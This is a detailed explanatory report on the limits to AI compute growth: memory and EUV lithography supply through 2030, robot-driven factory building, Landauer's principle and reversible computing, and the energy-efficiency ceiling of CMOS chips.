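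Forecasters initially underestimated the effect. In December 2025 the market research firm IDC (2025) treated a 2.9% fall in phone shipments in 2026 as a moderately pessimistic case. By February IDC (2026) expected a fall of 12.9%, and in August it forecast a record fall of 16.7%, with the average price up 27.6% to $581 (IDC, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). The deepest cuts are in cheap and mid-range phones. In March Patel said that the Chinese makers Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of these, and he expected a similar effect on personal computers.

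IDC notes that Apple and Samsung are better protected than most because long-term agreements let them secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. AI companies have easily outbid buyers without such agreements for the output of the same factories. But AI can grow only so far by taking memory from other buyers. If it already had half of all memory, taking the rest would only double its supply, enough for about nine months of growth at the recent pace of sales.

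### How much lithography machines could support in 2030

By Patel's account, EUV machines will become the tightest constraint in 2028 or 2029, because both processors and memory need them and their supply grows slowly. His figures make it possible to estimate how much AI capacity the world's machines could support. For one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, released in 2026, he counts about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV exposures (55,000 × 20), and the others bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so:

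- 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 exposures per machine per year
- 2,000,000 / 591,000 = 3.38 machines to make one gigawatt of chips a year

Customers already had 250–300 machines in early 2026, and the calculation starts from 275. ASML plans to raise output by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would make 110. Suppose that it does both, that output stays at 110 in 2029, that each machine starts work the year after it ships, and that none retire. Then:

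- 275 + 65 + 85 + 110 + 110 = 645 machines at work in 2030
- 645 / 3.38 = 191 GW of AI chips a year, if the machines made nothing else

Patel reaches about 200 GW with slightly different assumptions. Converting gigawatts into computation requires an estimate of efficiency. The Colossus 2 site uses 845 watts of computing hardware per H100-equivalent. If new chips improve on that by 35% a year:

- 845 W / 1.35^4 = 254 W per H100-equivalent in 2030
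- 191 GW / 254 W = 750 million H100-equivalents, or 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s

That single year's production would be almost 19 times the world's entire stock in September 2026, but it would still fall short of the present trend. On that trend, sales would be about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and, growing 2.5-fold each year, would reach about 1.3 billion in 2030.

| Year | EUV machines at work | Most AI chips they could make (million H100-equivalents) | AI chip sales on trend (million H100-equivalents) | Share of machines AI would need |
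|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 96 | 33 | 34% |
| 2027 | 340 | 161 | 83 | 52% |
| 2028 | 425 | 271 | 207 | 76% |
| 2029 | 535 | 461 | 517 | 112% |
| 2030 | 645 | 750 | 1,290 | 172% |

On these assumptions, AI chip sales cannot stay on trend beyond 2028, even if phones and computers get no advanced chips. At about the same time, AI would start to need more new electricity than the IEA forecasts for the whole world.

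The dates could be off by a couple of years. For 2025, the same method implies that AI used about 23% of EUV machines, but Epoch AI found that it used about 12% of advanced processor wafers. These figures are not strictly comparable, because EUV machines also make memory and most AI chips of 2025 came from the older 5-nanometre processes. But if AI needs only half the share shown in the table, it would run out of machines in 2031 instead of 2029.

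Faster machines would also raise the limit. ASML has more than doubled the capabilities of its EUV machines since the first models, and it sells upgrades for those already in use. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce much more memory with each exposure. Chip companies could also return to 7-nanometre fabs, which can work without EUV, as Chinese manufacturers do now. Patel thinks this could happen if computation becomes valuable enough, but the chips would use more power and spend more time passing data to one another.

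Other steps could lower the limit. The calculation assumes that TSMC and the memory makers will have buildings ready for every machine, but Patel expects them to be short of space in 2026 and 2027.

### Growth by diversion and growth by building

The table also shows where the growth in sales comes from. Between 2026 and 2027, the efficiency of new chips improves 1.35-fold and the number of EUV machines at work grows 1.24-fold. For sales to grow 2.5-fold, AI's share of the machines must also grow 1.5-fold (1.35 × 1.24 × 1.5 = 2.5).

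Efficiency and the number of machines can keep growing for years, but AI's share of the machines can't exceed 100%. Once AI has nearly all of them, its sales can grow only as fast as efficiency and the number of machines allow. Between 2029 and 2030, sales would grow about 1.6-fold, doubling every 17 months instead of every nine. The world's computing capacity would still rise quickly, but more slowly than in the mid-2020s.

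Patel thinks there is already little room to move more capacity from phones and computers to AI, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. The table suggests more room, since AI would need only about half of the EUV machines in 2027. Both could be right, because capacity gets harder to divert as more of it moves to AI. Some of the remaining machines make processors for servers and high-end phones, whose buyers can pay more than buyers of cheap phones. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to steadier businesses, such as ordinary server processors, before AI chips.

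### Why equipment makers expand slowly

EUV machines, like power plants, cost little compared with a data centre. The three or four machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, roughly 2% of the cost of a gigawatt data centre. On cost alone, a much faster expansion would seem justified.

Patel gives two reasons why output has still grown slowly. The first is that ASML depends on more than ten thousand suppliers, a few of which do work that almost nobody else can do. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German firm Zeiss make the mirrors for ASML's machines, and that training more would take years. The second is that chip companies are cautious, because they have many times built factories during a boom and then lost money when demand collapsed. The chip designer, the fab and the equipment maker each discount their customers' forecasts, so a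 developer's request shrinks at every step. Even Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has encouraged TSMC only to double its most advanced capacity over the next decade, which is about 7% a year.

Events since the interview have weakened this argument somewhat. In March Patel expected ASML to make about 80 EUV machines in 2027 and slightly over 100 in 2030. By July ASML was planning for about 85 in 2027 and considering 110 in 2028, so it might reach Patel's 2030 level two years early. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, reported that the plan might ease concern about a production bottleneck. But demand kept rising. In September ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), ASML said in October that its planned supply would not fully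 meet demand in either 2027 or 2028 and that it was looking for ways to expand further.

A late expansion would make little difference by 2030 because EUV machines last a decade or more, and most of those in use in any year were built in earlier years. If ASML doubled its output in 2029, from 110 machines to 220, the number in use in 2030 would rise by only 17%. ASML and its suppliers would have to expand by 2027 or 2028 to substantially change the supply of chips in 2030.

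### Whether AI and robots could build factories faster

All these estimates assume that people will keep building factories at roughly the current speed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that advanced AI would change this in stages. AI would first direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, and the amount of physical labour could eventually double in a matter of days.

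Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, and in *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd thinks it reasonable to expect costs to fall by 20% each time production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes ten doublings, which would lower the cost to about $11,000.

The more detailed estimates suggest this will take several years to get going. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. It considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared. A robot factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox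 that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so their figures are a better guide to the first few years than to later ones.

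Chip factories would be harder to speed up than robot factories. Denain and Rivière note that chipmakers work in nanometres, whereas makers of reducers for robots work to tolerances of micrometres and need no clean rooms. They also find that in the most comparable historical cases, such as the production of tanks and fighter planes in the Second World War, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. ASML's response has been weaker so far. Its shipments of EUV machines grew 1.09-fold in 2025, and it plans 1.3-fold growth in 2027, which would multiply its growth factor by only about 1.2.

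AI could help chipmakers before capable robots arrive, because many of their delays have little to do with manual labour. Engineers spend months testing machines, tracing defects and adjusting thousands of process steps, and AI might do much of that analysis faster. ASML's plan to build each EUV machine in 15 or 16 weeks instead of 22 suggests that such gains are possible. If floor space were the only constraint, the same clean rooms could then produce about 40% more machines.

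Robots would probably come too late to affect chip supply this decade. Even if several million were available at the end of 2030 and cut fab construction time from two or three years to one, the first fabs they built would open at the end of 2031. Those fabs would also need EUV machines, and robots would speed up production of these machines only if they could do the specialised work at Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers.

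## Landauer's principle and reversible computing

Chip factories and power stations limit how fast AI computation can grow, and physics limits how many operations a computer can perform with each joule. The best-known physical limit is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It gives the least heat that any machine must release when it erases one bit of information. Ordinary chips erase bits at almost every step, so the principle limits their efficiency and that of any successor to silicon that works in the same way.

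### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, explain the principle with a one-bit memory. A particle sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle in the left well regardless of where it started. Afterwards nobody can tell from the memory whether it held a 0 or a 1. Physicists call an operation logically irreversible if its input cannot be determined from its output.

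The heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average. Entropy here measures how many states a system might be in. A memory with two equally likely states has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory that is certainly in one state has an entropy of zero. Erasure therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Raising the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by that amount takes heat equal to T times k ln 2, so

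heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this gives:

- 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit
- 1 / (2.9 × 10^-21) = about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule

A colder computer has a lower Landauer limit, but on Earth a refrigerator has to keep it cold. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 71 times lower than at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the whole gain.

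### Laboratory tests

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle directly, because the heat is so small. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a single particle's movements and the forces on it, without measuring a temperature change.

Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switching 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart created two wells that could hold the bead. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting. Slower erasures released less heat, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. The average heat excludes runs in which the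 bead ended in the wrong well.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a much higher barrier. They tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera, and every 10 milliseconds a computer applied an electric force equal to the force two real wells would have exerted at the particle's position. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could end in either well, so the memory still had two possible states, and the work was only 0.05 kT. The control is the stronger evidence for Landauer's explanation because it shows that erasure takes work because information is lost, and that moving the barrier takes almost none.

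The limit applies to averages. In some of Jun and colleagues' runs, random jostling by the water did part of the work, and erasure took less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of such tests, also describes an experiment with two unequal wells in which the average work of erasure was below the limit. A computer can't use this to get around the limit, because pushing the particle into the roomier well takes less work, but the machine has to make up the difference when it next writes the other value.

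### From erasures to operations

Converting Landauer's limit into a ceiling on FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) subtracts the bits that come out of an operation from the bits that go in. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for some intermediate steps. At about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

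Forethought puts present chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, six and a half orders of magnitude below the ceiling. An H100 performs 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision, seven orders below it. If efficiency kept improving by 35% a year from Forethought's starting point, chips would reach the ceiling in about 50 years. Conventional silicon will probably stop improving long before then, since Epoch AI estimates that its efficiency can increase only about 200-fold.

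Counting only the information in each token that a language model produces gives a far larger gap. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports an estimate on this basis by Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov. They take each token to contain 12 bits, for a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, and find that today's chips use about 50 quintillion (5 × 10^19) times more. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that 12 bits is a working value between the 16.6 bits needed to choose one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and the three to five bits of information that each token of English text carries because English is so predictable.

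This method ignores all the calculations inside the model, which matters far more than the choice between 4 and 16 bits. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11. By Forethought's count, these erase 2 × 10^12 bits, more than 100 billion times the 12 bits in the token.

The answers differ so much partly because they depend on the scale at which lost bits are counted. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the school method takes 64 one-bit multiplications and about 56 one-bit additions. If a chip discards about one bit at each of these steps, it erases around 120 bits per operation. Most of a language model's operations are used to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 2 × 4,096^3 operations, but the result has only 4,096^2 fewer numbers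 than the two inputs combined. At 8 bits per number, the loss is about 0.001 bits per operation.

| What the computer erases | Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| A bit at every step inside a multiplication | 120 | 3 × 10^18 |
| The excess of inputs over output in each operation | 10 | 3 × 10^19 |
| The excess of inputs over output in each matrix multiplication | 0.001 | 4 × 10^23 |
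| Only the finished token | 6 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^30 |

The ceilings span twelve orders of magnitude, although the physics is the same in every row. Which ceiling applies depends on how many of its intermediate results the computer erases. An ordinary chip overwrites them all, so its ceiling is about 3 × 10^18. Forethought's figure is already somewhat generous, since it assumes a circuit that can multiply two numbers while discarding almost nothing. The token-based ceiling would apply only to a machine that performed 200 billion operations without erasing any intermediate results, so it is a poor guide to how much ordinary chips could improve.

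### Why real devices need more than the minimum

Heat makes particles and electrons move at random, and a memory with too low a barrier will flip by itself. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of crossing at each attempt is roughly e^(-E/kT). Suppose that heat jostles each bit 10^12 times a second and that a memory of 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) should suffer only one such error a year:

- 10^12 bits × 10^12 attempts per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^31 attempts
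- ln(3 × 10^31) = 72, so E must be about 72 kT, or roughly 100 times Landauer's limit

A computer could in principle recover this energy after each use, but standard chips lose all the energy of a signal every time it switches (Hänninen, Lent and colleagues, 2014). Signals on real chips also carry far more than 72 kT, partly because they have to charge wires as well as transistors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical logic signal will reach a minimum of about 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030, about 70,000 times Landauer's limit.

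Tolerating errors lowers the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Neri and López-Suárez (2016) measured the relation between heat and errors in a tiny mechanical memory in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*. The reduction is small unless errors are very common. By the formula that Bérut and colleagues give for imperfect erasure, a 1% failure rate lowers the minimum by only 8%. A 20% failure rate lowers it by 72%, but few computers could work with such a memory.

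Faster erasure also takes more energy. A machine reaches kT ln 2 only if it erases infinitely slowly, and *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) confirms that the extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed. For Bérut and colleagues' bead, the heat in units of kT was about 0.69 + 8.15/t, where t is the time in seconds, so a ten-second erasure took about twice the minimum. The coefficient of 1/t depends on the device and is far smaller for electrons than for a bead in water. At very high speeds, *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) finds more heat than the simple 1/t formula predicts.

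Physical limits still allow very fast erasure, however. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, suggest that erasing a bit takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature this is 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds, about 20,000 times shorter than one cycle of a 2-gigahertz clock.

Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computation, but its limits are too remote to matter this century because heat and power will stop computers from speeding up long before they reach them. Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second, while the world's AI chips together perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. Even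 a signal with no more energy than Landauer's limit could change about 10^13 times a second, thousands of times faster than a chip's clock.

A superconducting memory bit from 2026 comes close to Landauer's limit, but it is slow and must be kept very cold. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, back and forth between two positions a few nanometres apart. Working at 4.2 kelvin, they estimated that at 150,000 erasures a second, each erasure would use about five times Landauer's limit at that temperature. The estimate comes from a simulation matched to their measurements, because their method needs a continuous back-and-forth force and cannot measure a single erasure.

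The vortex that took so little energy to move also hopped between its two positions by itself several thousand times a second, so it would lose its data in under a millisecond. At another place in the film, a vortex would stay put for days, but moving it took more energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that cooling takes away much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. Even with perfect refrigeration, the total energy would be five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

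### How a computer can avoid erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat release for erasing information, but not for other operations. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites an experiment in which a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released only 0.01 kT of heat. A computer that never lost information could therefore, in principle, use far less energy than the limit seems to allow.

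A reversible computer needs different logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. According to IEEE's *Reversible Computing*, a computation is reversible only if each output could have come from just one input. An ordinary AND gate isn't reversible because it outputs 1 only if both its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate is reversible. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

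The unwanted outputs accumulate, and erasing them at the end would use as much energy as erasing them along the way. Charles Bennett found the solution in 1973, as Works in Progress recounts. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values and leaves only the input and the answer.

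This takes about twice as many steps, and the computer has to store every leftover until it starts running backwards. At 10 bits per operation, a model with 100 billion parameters would accumulate 250 gigabytes of leftovers for each token. The computer can store less by reversing earlier. It computes the first half of the program, saves the halfway state, computes the second half, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the saved state. This takes three half-runs instead of two. Each half can be split again. After ten rounds of splitting, the program has 1,024 pieces and the computer needs room for only about eleven saved states, but it runs 3^10 = 59,049 pieces, or 58 times the original work. Every extra step uses some energy, so a reversible computer uses less energy overall only if it saves more on the original steps than it uses on the extra ones.

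Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits that implement it don't waste it. When an ordinary chip switches a wire from 0 to 1, it connects the wire abruptly to the power supply. Half the energy the supply delivers turns into heat, and the other half is stored on the wire and lost when the wire switches back. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the supply, usually through a resonator, a component in which energy oscillates. To lower a voltage gradually, the circuit needs information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Hänninen and colleagues therefore conclude that only logically reversible circuits can take full advantage of the method.

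The energy lost in an adiabatic circuit is roughly inversely proportional to the time each switch takes. Hannah Earley, a founder of the British reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that running the clock at half the speed reduces energy by a factor of four. That factor applies to the energy used per second. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so the energy per operation halves. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed with half the power. Transistors also leak a little current constantly, and if the clock is too slow, this leakage outweighs the savings.

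### What the prototypes have saved

Vaire has built the most advanced prototype, a test chip called Ice River. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a scientist at the company who worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonating power supply on the chip.

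Vaire had earlier announced a saving of 50%, as Kahn reported in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show* (2025). The difference may depend on which part of the chip the company measured. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a saving of 44% on a simple bank of capacitors, where a conventional supply would have used 1.77 times as much energy, but only 29% on an adder, where it would have used 1.41 times as much. The adder is the better guide to computing because it does arithmetic.

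A 30% saving equals a little over one year of ordinary improvement in AI chips. Vaire's goal is an AI processor almost 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Ice River provides little evidence about whether that is possible. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company made the chip with an older 22-nanometre process and put most of its effort into the resonator, leaving the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire planned to improve the logic in a second chip, but its news page listed no measurements from one as of September 2026. In simulations, Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) found that adiabatic circuits using conventional transistors could cut switching energy about tenfold, well above the savings measured so far.

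Outside experts are interested but cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He points out that adiabatic computing is slow. Manufacturers could compensate by packing the cooler chips more densely, but they would have to pay for more chips.

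That objection is especially strong for AI in the 2020s, because chips are scarce and cost much more than the electricity they use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running a kilowatt of equipment for five years costs about $4,400, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 to build a kilowatt of AI data centre. Halving the electricity would save $2,200, far less than doubling the number of chips would cost. The extra chips would also need more wafers and more time on EUV machines, which AI could exhaust by about 2029. Reversible computing would become more attractive if chips became cheap and plentiful while power or cooling remained scarce. An AI developer might then replace one fast chip with a hundred slow ones to use a hundredth of the energy.

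## The efficiency limit of conventional silicon chips

Ordinary chips could become several hundred thousand times as efficient as they are now before reaching the limit set by Landauer's principle, but CMOS, the technology behind almost all of them, will probably stop improving much sooner. A CMOS chip represents each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage, and it computes by charging and discharging billions of transistors and the wires between them. The minimum energy this takes depends on how small the parts can get and how low the voltage can go.

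### Koomey's law

Computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation. Nvidia's 2016 P100 chip used on the order of picojoules (trillionths of a joule), more than twelve orders of magnitude less, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Engineers call this trend Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey, who found that operations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years. In *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (2015), Koomey reported that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.7 years after 2000.

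The energy needed to switch a circuit depends on the square of its voltage. Until about 2005, manufacturers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. Gains in efficiency slowed after they had to stop lowering it, which they did because transistors built for lower voltages leak more current when they are off.

Estimates of how quickly AI chips become more efficient depend on the number format. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of graphics chips used for machine learning doubled every 3.0 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years for 16-bit operations.

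Supercomputers are a useful comparison because their standard ranking test has always used 64-bit numbers. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The record was 65.4 billion operations per joule in 2023 (*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, 2025) and 73.3 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026), a gain of only 12% in about three years. This is partly because chip designers now favour AI. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, achieves at most a quarter of the record efficiency on 64-bit numbers.

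### The energy of switching transistors

The most cited estimate of where CMOS will stop comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They considered 4-bit operations, the shortest format that seemed practical for AI, and calculated the least energy that a chip could use on transistors, wires and leakage. For transistors,

FLOP per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per operation).

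Ho and colleagues estimated the first factor, the energy per transistor switch, by raising Landauer's limit by one to two orders of magnitude so that heat would not flip transistors at random. Their estimate was 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, similar to the values in earlier studies. They gave Landauer's limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is nearer to kT than to the correct kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. This error is a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with the factor of 33 between the ends of their range.

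The second factor came from the design of a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. In a working chip only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, so an operation could take as few as 30 switches. Real chips also need circuits to fetch instructions and direct data, and these could raise the number to 3,000. Multiplying out the two ranges gives:

- Best case: 1 / (3 × 10^-20 × 30) = 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule
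- Worst case: 1 / (10^-18 × 3,000) = 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule

Current chips contain far more circuitry than their multipliers alone. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or 148,000 transistors per operation. A 16-bit multiplier should need only about 4,800.

### The energy of charging wires

Raising the voltage of a wire means filling it with charge, and lowering the voltage means draining the charge away. A wire's capacitance is the charge it takes for each volt, and the energy lost in one cycle of filling and draining is the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Therefore

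FLOP per joule = 1 / (capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²).

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Chips of about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre (farads) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | about 240 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | about 15,000 (16-bit) |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 0.7 |

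- Best case: 1 / (2 × 10^-11 × 12.5 × 10^-9 × 30 × 0.1²) = 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule
- Worst case: 1 / (2 × 10^-10 × 190 × 10^-9 × 3,000 × 0.6²) = 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18. The upper figure looks like a misprint, since they give about 10^19 elsewhere.

Wires matter so much because they have not improved as transistors have. A transistor that is half as long and half as wide takes roughly a quarter of the energy to switch. The capacitance of a metre of wire depends mainly on its shape and the material around it, so shrinking everything leaves it almost unchanged. It has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads since at least 2007, while the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. By 2004 wires accounted for about half of one processor's switching energy.

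Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because energy use depends on the square of the voltage. Cutting it from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce energy use 49-fold. But at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change a transistor's current tenfold. Physicists have calculated that transistors could in theory switch at 36 millivolts, but they would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues judged that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy savings, so they set their minimum at 0.1 volts.

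### Leakage and the combined limit

Transistors that are off still pass a little current. With the leakage typical of older, flat transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's rated power. Manufacturers avoided this in the 2010s by switching to FinFETs, in which the gate that controls the current wraps around a raised fin of silicon. At the leakage one study found for FinFETs, the chip would waste only about 0.01 watts, and another estimate suggests the figure could be much lower. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out of their final estimate, though it still indirectly limits how far the voltage can be reduced.

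They then drew random values from all the ranges and added up the energy used by transistors and wires. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A rough recalculation from the listed inputs gives 5–7 × 10^15, so the apparent misprint doesn't seem to have affected the result.

To compare this with an H100, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does for the school method of multiplication. A 16-bit operation then costs 16 times as much as a 4-bit one:

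- 4.7 × 10^15 / 16 = 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule
- 2.9 × 10^14 / (1.4 × 10^12) = about 207 times the efficiency of an H100

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, and a 95% range runs from about 9 to 5,000 times.

At the paper's doubling time of 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings, or 21 years, so chips would reach the limit in about 2044.

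### What the newest chips have gained

According to Nvidia, Rubin chips perform 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that customers can run each chip at up to 2,300 watts, and that Nvidia recommends 1,800 watts for the best efficiency. Dividing the speeds by these two power levels gives the efficiency ranges below. The upper ends are slightly too high, because a chip runs a little slower at 1,800 watts.

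| Format | H100 (FLOP per joule) | Rubin (FLOP per joule) | Gain in four years | Gain left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 1.2–1.6-fold | 130–170-fold |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 2.7–3.4-fold | 120–155-fold |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | not applicable | 240–310-fold |

Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on a Rubin would improve efficiency at least 11-fold. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 2.7 is the improvement from the H100 to Rubin at 8 bits. That improvement also came partly from a choice of format. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones.

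The 4-bit row also shows a weakness in the 207-fold estimate. Under the square rule, an H100's 16-bit efficiency is equivalent to 2.3 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which is more than a Rubin achieves. On real chips, halving the number of bits usually only doubles the speed, because the chip still has to move and store the numbers. Ho and colleagues calculated the limit for 4-bit operations, so the newest chips are further from it at 4 bits than they estimated the 2023 chips to be.

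The energy used per transistor in each clock cycle is a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the format. Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.38 gigahertz, against 1.83 for the H100:

- H100: 700 W / (80 × 10^9 × 1.83 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^-18 joules
- Rubin: 2,300 W / (336 × 10^9 × 2.38 × 10^9) = 2.9 × 10^-18 joules

This is a 1.7-fold improvement in four years, or about 14% a year. The comparison is rough, because the two chips may leave different shares of their transistors idle.

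Nvidia's longer record also suggests that smaller transistors contribute little. In the talk *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024), the company's chief scientist, put the efficiency gain of its chips over 12 years at 1,250-fold. Their speed rose about 5,000-fold, which Dally attributed to shorter number formats (roughly 32-fold), more complex instructions (12.5-fold), better manufacturing processes (3-fold), larger chips (2-fold) and skipping zeros (2-fold).

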